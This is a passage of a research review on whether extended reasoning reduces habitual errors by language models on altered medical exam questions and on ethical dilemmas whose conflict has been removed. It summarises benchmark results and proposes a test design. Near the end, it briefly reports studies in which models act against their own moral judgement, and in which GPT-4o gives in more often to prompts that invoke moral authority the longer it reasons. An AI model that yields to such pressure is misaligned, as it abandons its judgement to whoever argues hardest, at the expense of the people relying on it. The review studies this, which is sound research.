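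Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions. But as with the same edit by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, accuracy can also fall because the question becomes harder or because models avoid "none of the above". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that even a 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and pick the least wrong one, which would also lead them to choose "none of the above" too rarely.

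*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 28 models with MMLU questions, again with step-by-step prompts. Accuracy stayed close to normal when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, but fell by 30% to 50% when it was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Students had the same difficulty in an earlier study that the paper cites, where their average score fell from 61% to 42%.

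They also trained a small Llama model on questions that included "None of the above" as an option. Its accuracy doubled from 29% to 58% on questions where that option was correct, while its accuracy on standard questions stayed at about 63%. The model had therefore failed many questions in the first group because it mishandled the option, not because it lacked the knowledge. But when the option was wrong, accuracy fell from 64% to 55%, so the training seems to have partly replaced a habit of avoiding the option with a habit of choosing it.

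The drops that Bedi and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that models had memorised particular medical questions. The two reasoning models made fewer errors, whatever caused the drops.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) tested whether 14 models had memorised the questions by giving them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct each question. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, could do this for about one question in four. They were still accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory of the questions probably explains little of their scores. The answer options mattered more. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to answer without them, though giving a free answer is also harder.

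No one seems to have published results of the replacement test on late-2026 models. In March 2026, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* still listed the test as future work.

### Familiar cues that suggest the wrong action

When a familiar method keeps someone from finding a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, or fixation. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) present the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions they wrote to provoke this effect. To limit errors from missing knowledge, they kept only questions that at least two of three physician reviewers considered reasonable for a new medical graduate.

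Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual response. Others leave out something the doctor needs to know and include seeking more information as an option. A third kind describes a patient whose test result is near the usual treatment threshold, but to whom that threshold does not apply.

In one question, a patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, has become less alert. Doctors would normally worry about bleeding in the brain and order a CT scan of the head. But this patient has anencephaly and, as the question has it, no brain. The correct reasoning takes three steps:

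1. A brain bleed requires a brain.
2. This patient has no brain.
3. The patient therefore cannot have a brain bleed, and a scan to look for one is pointless.

The correct answer is to get more clinical information, such as how long the patient has been drowsy. GPT-4o instead answered that an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, made a bleed possible. But a patient without a brain could not be expected to have a normal EEG. The question simplifies the medicine, since babies with anencephaly usually have some brainstem and rarely live long. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to see such cases and use them only to study how models fail.

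The models, from 2024 and early 2025, did poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. All the models were prompted to reason step by step. R1 and V3 are closely related and scored only two points apart, which suggests that training for reasoning made little difference here.

In some cases, the models used their reasoning to justify the habitual answer. One question involves an unreliable blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb. The usual response to a doubtful reading is to take another, and o1 chose this, claiming that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist. R1's chain of thought contained the same false idea, so a longer chain had let the model invent a fact that made the usual action seem possible.

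### Newer models on the same questions

In January 2026, the same team reported much better results from newer reasoning models run at their highest effort (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast were not statistically significantly different from the physicians' 66%. The newer reasoning models also scored higher than the non-reasoning ones. On the blood-pressure question, GPT-5.1 rejected the repeat measurement and based treatment on the patient's condition.

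Both studies also looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had missed. They put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. A model counted as confidently right if it answered correctly at least 11 times, and as confidently wrong if it answered correctly only four times or fewer.

| Model | Confidently right | Confidently wrong | Mixed |
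|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (first study) | 9 questions | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (second study) | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The five best models in the second study were confidently right on 55% to 70% of these questions, while the physicians averaged 36%. Shidara and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning models may be less prone to fixation than people. But the comparison favours the models, because the questions were chosen for the physicians' mistakes, not the models'. "Confidence" here also means only consistency. Opus gave mostly wrong answers to a quarter of the questions, as one would expect if a habit determined the answer each time.

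The overall scores are uncertain too. Because there were only five physicians, their average could plausibly lie between 55% and 75%. The paper gives Opus a margin of error of about one point, but this covers only variation between runs. If the 100 questions are treated as a sample of many possible ones, the margin of error is about eight points.

More importantly, neither study ran one model at different levels of reasoning effort, and newer models may have trained on the public questions. The questions also have no matched versions in which the familiar action is right. Fifty-three of them offer the option of seeking more information, so a model could also have gained points just by becoming more cautious.

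### Edited cases in which the diagnosis should change

Paired cases avoid that last problem. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an original case and a variant in which a language model replaced the evidence that distinguishes one disease from its closest rival. The rest of the patient's story stays the same, but the correct diagnosis changes. The main measure is

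$$\text{trap rate}=\frac{\text{pairs with the original right and its diagnosis repeated on the variant}}{\text{pairs with the original right}}$$

| Model | Originals right | Both versions right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

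When GPT-5 diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis on the variant 52% of the time, gave the variant's correct diagnosis 29% of the time, and gave another answer 19% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore repeats of the original diagnosis.

Some of these repeats may be reasonable. The researchers chose originals in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, and even the best models got little more than half of the originals right. Three models, including GPT-5, checked the variants, and a pair stayed in the set if at least two accepted the new diagnosis. GPT-5 may recognise a diagnosis it would not reach by itself, or the checkers may have accepted faulty cases. Physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96%, which makes faulty cases a less likely explanation.

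Chen and colleagues classified the errors but did not compare thinking on with thinking off. GPT-5 ignored the key evidence in over 35% of its errors, analysed it too little in 43%, and explained it away in favour of its first diagnosis in 22%. Longer reasoning might correct the errors caused by too little analysis, but it could make explaining away worse by giving the model more room to justify its first diagnosis.

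A more structured procedure lowered Qwen3-32B's trap rate from 43% to 38%, and to 34% when the model could also use lessons from solved training cases. The model listed the patient's findings separately from its first guesses, looked up evidence that distinguishes the candidate diseases, and checked what each disease should have caused. Because the procedure retrieves outside medical knowledge, the gain does not come from reasoning alone.

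### GPT-5.2 with less and more thinking

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared two modes of GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from an official sample paper for MRCP Part 1, a British exam for doctors training in internal medicine. The researchers put each question three times to GPT-5.2 Instant, which does little reasoning before it answers, and three times to GPT-5.2 Thinking. They started a new chat each time and turned web access off.

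Instant answered 94.8% of the 579 prompts correctly and Thinking 97.2%, so thinking cut the errors from 30 to 16. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared individual responses, but not when they counted a question as correct if at least two of its three answers were right. By that standard, only Thinking was correct on six questions, and only Instant on one.

The errors occurred on 11 questions with Thinking and 12 with Instant, but Thinking averaged 1.5 errors per affected question, compared with 2.5 for Instant. Thinking therefore mainly made the wrong answers less consistent, and an occasional error is easier to catch by asking again.

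Two reviewers who did not know the mode assigned each wrong answer to one type of error:

| Main error | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts or misreads the question | 9 | 3 |
| Prefers a familiar diagnosis (availability bias) | 7 | 4 |
| Adds an unnecessary diagnosis, test or treatment | 4 | 2 |
| Favours evidence for an existing diagnosis | 3 | 2 |
| Overlooks a key detail | 3 | 0 |
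| Settles on an answer too early | 3 | 0 |
| Reasons illogically or incompletely | 1 | 3 |
| Relies too much on the first information (anchoring) | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts the first option that is good enough | 0 | 1 |

Availability bias is the closest match to a memorised-pattern error, since the reviewers' definition mentions diagnoses that are probably over-represented in training data. Instant made seven of these errors across three questions and Thinking made four across two, which is too few questions to show a real effect. The clearest reduction was in misread questions, though this also comes from only a handful of items.

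Longer reasoning reduced accuracy on a question about how a drug disturbs the body's salts. Instant chose the well-known mechanism, which was correct, in two of three attempts. Thinking identified the same mechanism but rejected it as "too trivial", looked for a less obvious one, and was wrong twice. A model that learned to avoid familiar answers in general would therefore make new errors.

The exam was so easy for GPT-5.2 that it left little room for improvement, and its questions were not altered to mislead. OpenAI does not disclose the settings of the two modes, so they may differ in more than reasoning length. Diyasena and colleagues also cite mixed results on other tasks. GPT-5 Thinking scored 96.5% on questions about radiology guidelines, compared with 88.5% for Instant, but GPT-5.2 Thinking matched anaesthetists' ratings of patients less often than Instant did (69% against 75%).

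### Thinking budgets and habits that remain

More thinking seems to help on medical questions in general. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and found that accuracy rose almost steadily with larger reasoning budgets. mARC was one of the harder sets, with an average score of 36.8% across a group that included many small models. The gains are for the whole collection, so they do not show whether thinking reduces fixation.

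Some habitual answers may persist because the model lacks the fact that would correct them, and longer reasoning will not supply it. Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, tested four models on 209 Japanese questions about kidney medicine. GPT-5 scored 87.6% and GPT-4o 69.9%, with a similar gap between two Gemini models. All four missed 15 questions, many of which depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics. On one, they named obesity as a major risk factor, in line with international standards, although the Japanese guideline does not include it in its main risk tiers.

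Models that think at length can also stick with their first diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often appears as dark patches on the skin, and missed a more likely diagnosis, the return of a lymphoma. In another case, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking attributed a patient's illness to infection in all three rounds, but the cause was a bone-marrow disorder.

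A larger thinking budget did not reduce anchoring in a test outside medicine. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models from four families decision problems with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Five of the problems tested anchoring, and no increase in the limit lowered it on all five. A one-line instruction to restate the anchor before answering lowered it on all five, but with so few problems the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

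## Does longer reasoning help when an ethical dilemma has been altered?

Errors are harder to identify in ethics than in riddles or exam questions, because people may reasonably disagree about the answer. Suppose a child will die without a blood transfusion and the parents refuse it for religious reasons. An answer that favours the child's life over the parents' wishes is not an error just because some readers would decide differently.

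If the case states that the parents have agreed to the transfusion, a model that recommends overriding their refusal has misread the case, whatever its values. So has a model that discusses whether a patient should disclose something the patient has already disclosed. Either mistake is a memorised-pattern error if the model is following the familiar version of the dilemma.

A response that mentions the old conflict makes an error only if it asserts or assumes something that the case rules out. It would not be an error, for example, to acknowledge the parents' consent and add that they could still withdraw it.

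In the original trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, usually favour diverting it, while deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rights, are more likely to object. In a variant collected by cpldcpu, the five people are already dead and the one on the other track is alive. Diverting the trolley would kill someone and save nobody, so utilitarians and deontologists would both oppose it, and a model that recommends it has misread the case. According to the collection's notes from 2024, only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo solved this variant.

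### Cases whose conflict was already resolved

*ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) tested several models, including o1, on altered puzzles and medical ethics cases. The preprint appeared in September 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI introduced o1-preview.

The altered surgeon riddle rules out the usual answer by stating that only the boy was in the accident, his father is the surgeon, and his mother is a social worker. The models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. In the altered ethics cases, a patient had already disclosed the critical information, or the parents had already consented, but the models discussed the standard dilemma as if it were unresolved.

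Soffer and colleagues report that o1 improved only slightly on earlier models and detected the changes to the dilemmas in "only a few instances". They suggest that a model trained to write a chain of thought may still follow sequences that were very common in its training text, including well-known ethical debates.

The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai's announcement describes a version of the transfusion case in which the parents had consented. Many of the models still recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had not made. The announcement does not report results for reasoning models separately, so it neither supports nor contradicts the preprint's finding about o1.

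These few hand-made cases show convincingly that the error exists, since anyone can check the answers against the text, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. If a model failed five of ten such cases, its failure rate on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Soffer and colleagues also compared o1 only with other models, so its small improvement may not come from longer reasoning.

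A reader is less likely to take the change for a typing error here than in the altered riddles, because a statement that the parents have consented looks much less like a slip than one odd word does. However, asking what a doctor should do still suggests there is a decision to make, which may encourage a model to look for a conflict.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the altered surgeon riddle to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. On this view, the person or model gives a learned answer too quickly, and one such failure does not prove that they cannot reason. If speed is the problem, longer reasoning should help, provided the model uses it to reread the case rather than elaborate on the familiar debate.

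No one seems to have published a retest of the altered ethics cases on models from late 2026.

### Trolley problems and differences in values

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, a larger study of medical trolley problems. Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues asked 14 models for yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, ten times each. The least utilitarian models, a version of GPT-4 and Google's Gemma, chose the utilitarian option in 20% of answers, and Qwen2 7B did so in 80%. The two reasoning models were in between, with 44% for o1-preview and 38% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

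These percentages mainly measure the models' values, because nobody had altered the dilemmas to make one answer contradict the facts. o1-preview and the Llama model must also have each changed their answer to at least one dilemma. They gave 22 and 19 utilitarian answers, whereas a model that answered each dilemma the same way every time would have given a multiple of ten.

Some models approved actions that Sorin and colleagues consider plainly unethical, such as amputating a limb without consent. A yes-or-no answer does not show whether a model put the benefit to others above consent or overlooked the lack of consent.

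Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, found a larger difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini. They asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, and 1,000 times whether to push a large man off a bridge in the footbridge dilemma, where nothing else will stop the trolley. GPT-4o answered yes to the trolley question 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. On the footbridge question, GPT-4o answered yes 0% of the time and o1-mini 40.1%, although o1-mini refused to answer a third of the time.

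GPT-4o often avoided a clear answer, which could exaggerate its difference from o1-mini. In a replication, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o answered yes to the trolley question 303 times in 1,000 and no 207 times. Among clear answers, 57% were yes in the first study and 59% in the replication, both far below o1-mini's rate. The two models therefore seem to lean differently, but they differ in more than their reasoning.

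This result provides little evidence about recall errors because the prompt named each dilemma without describing it ("You know the Trolley Problem"). The models had to rely on memory, and there were no altered details for them to miss. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which tested reasoning and ordinary models on a wider range of trolley problems, notes that few studies systematically compare the two types of model.

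### Answers that depend on labels or wording

A model's apparent values may also depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave Llama 2 7B 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. When they labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model's valid answers were split almost evenly between the labels. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The new labels reversed nearly all of its apparent preferences, such as whether to spare the young or the old.

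This is inconsistency rather than a difference in values, because the groups at risk were the same. The preference for one label might itself be a pattern learned in training, but the study did not investigate where it came from. Llama 2 is not a reasoning model, so the result cannot show whether a chain of thought would have corrected the problem.

*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios designed to trigger biases, and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. It measured bias by how much the answers differed between versions of a scenario, and rigidity by their Shannon entropy:

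$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses that give answer $i$. The entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same answer, and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two options.

One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its answers were rigid. That rigidity may help explain the result, because a model that recommends the same treatment every time will show no bias on this measure, whether or not it has considered the wording. Other biases persisted across the models, including hindsight bias and the decoy effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar one look better.

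The models' answers differed from the physicians' in all ten scenarios, but this does not make the models wrong, since the scenarios exploit biases that physicians have. The study therefore measures sensitivity to wording and differences in judgement, not recall of a familiar case. On diagnostic questions, *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* likewise found that using the reasoning versions of two open models did not consistently prevent bias.

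### Moral judgements with thinking on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the same models with and without thinking on 100 moral scenarios. Each model answered every scenario three times per mode, and Madur took the majority verdict. The models also named the ethical theory behind each answer. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in personal details such as race, age or religion. The last column shows how many of these ten received inconsistent verdicts.

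| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Inconsistent verdicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 2 → 1 |

Thinking rarely changed a model's verdict, but more often changed the ethical theory the model used to justify it. Some of these changes are probably chance, because verdicts also varied between repeated answers in the same mode, on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Madur concludes that thinking reduces inconsistency across personal details, but the improvement was one or two scenarios per model. Claude wrote so little that its result hardly tests extended reasoning, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking.

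With thinking off, the models disagreed on 21 scenarios. Their verdicts on these were somewhat closer together with thinking on. But Madur had selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so a second run without thinking might also have produced more agreement.

Many of the scenarios are famous, and Madur acknowledges that the study cannot separate a memorised verdict from a reasoned one.

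*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) studied a difference in values more directly. In its dilemma, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. Among human participants, 67.6% would give the kidney to the patient without that history. Most of the models chose at random, although they agreed with people that the patient with the history was responsible for the behaviour.

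Seven of the models ran with thinking both on and off. Five of them rated the patient as more responsible with thinking on, but the models still overwhelmingly chose at random. Their chains of thought mostly acknowledged the patient's responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment to fairness. It could also be a habit from training that the chain of thought merely justifies. Either way, choosing at random is not a misreading, because it contradicts nothing in the description.

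Altering the details changed the models' answers. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4% of the time when the first patient had known that the behaviour was risky, but only 12.6% of the time when the first patient could not easily have known. People's answers changed much less. Models therefore don't ignore details in every ethical dilemma, though this one has no famous stock answer that they could have repeated instead.

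Two other studies suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models acted against their own moral judgement less after thinking about what was at stake than after an equally long task unrelated to morality. Llama 3.1's level of this behaviour was about 30% of its level after the unrelated task, and OLMo 3's was about 72%, although OLMo 3 rarely finished its reasoning within the 512-token limit.

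In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), the more GPT-4o reasoned, the more often it gave in when a prompt invoked moral authority. The rate was 10% at baseline, 32% with one or two sentences of reasoning, and 56% with no length limit. The model may have used its reasoning to develop the prompt's argument instead of testing it. Both studies concern pressure, not familiar cases, but reasoning that develops the standard debate about refused consent could do similar harm.

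### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have run the same model with thinking on and off on dilemmas whose conflict had been removed. Testing models on new dilemmas would not be enough to answer the question. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 original cases and ran five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, three times on each. They defined no right answers, so the results show only how much the models agreed with each other and how consistent each model's answers were. R1 gave the same answer all three times in 85% of cases, the lowest of the five. Llama 3 8B, a small, older model, did so in every case, so a consistent answer need not come from careful reasoning.

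A suitable test would need three versions of every case:

| Version | Example | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Religious parents refuse a life-saving transfusion | Assuming that they have consented |
| Variant | The same parents have consented | Assuming that they still refuse |
| Reworded control | Parents who worried that a plaster cast would keep their child out of a swimming competition have agreed to it | Assuming that they still refuse |

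Researchers could use the original dilemma to detect a model that had simply learned to assume consent, and the controls to compare the familiarity penalty with thinking on and off.

The prompt should state that all the details are correct, and graders should not know which mode produced a response. They should record misread facts separately from recommendations they disagree with. After each recommendation, the researchers could ask the model whether the parents had consented. Asking beforehand would draw the model's attention to the detail it is supposed to notice on its own.

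Such a test would also need many more than a handful of cases. If thinking corrected the model's answer on 20 of every 100 variants and introduced an error on 5, the test would need about 85 different cases for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more to show that the familiarity penalty had fallen.
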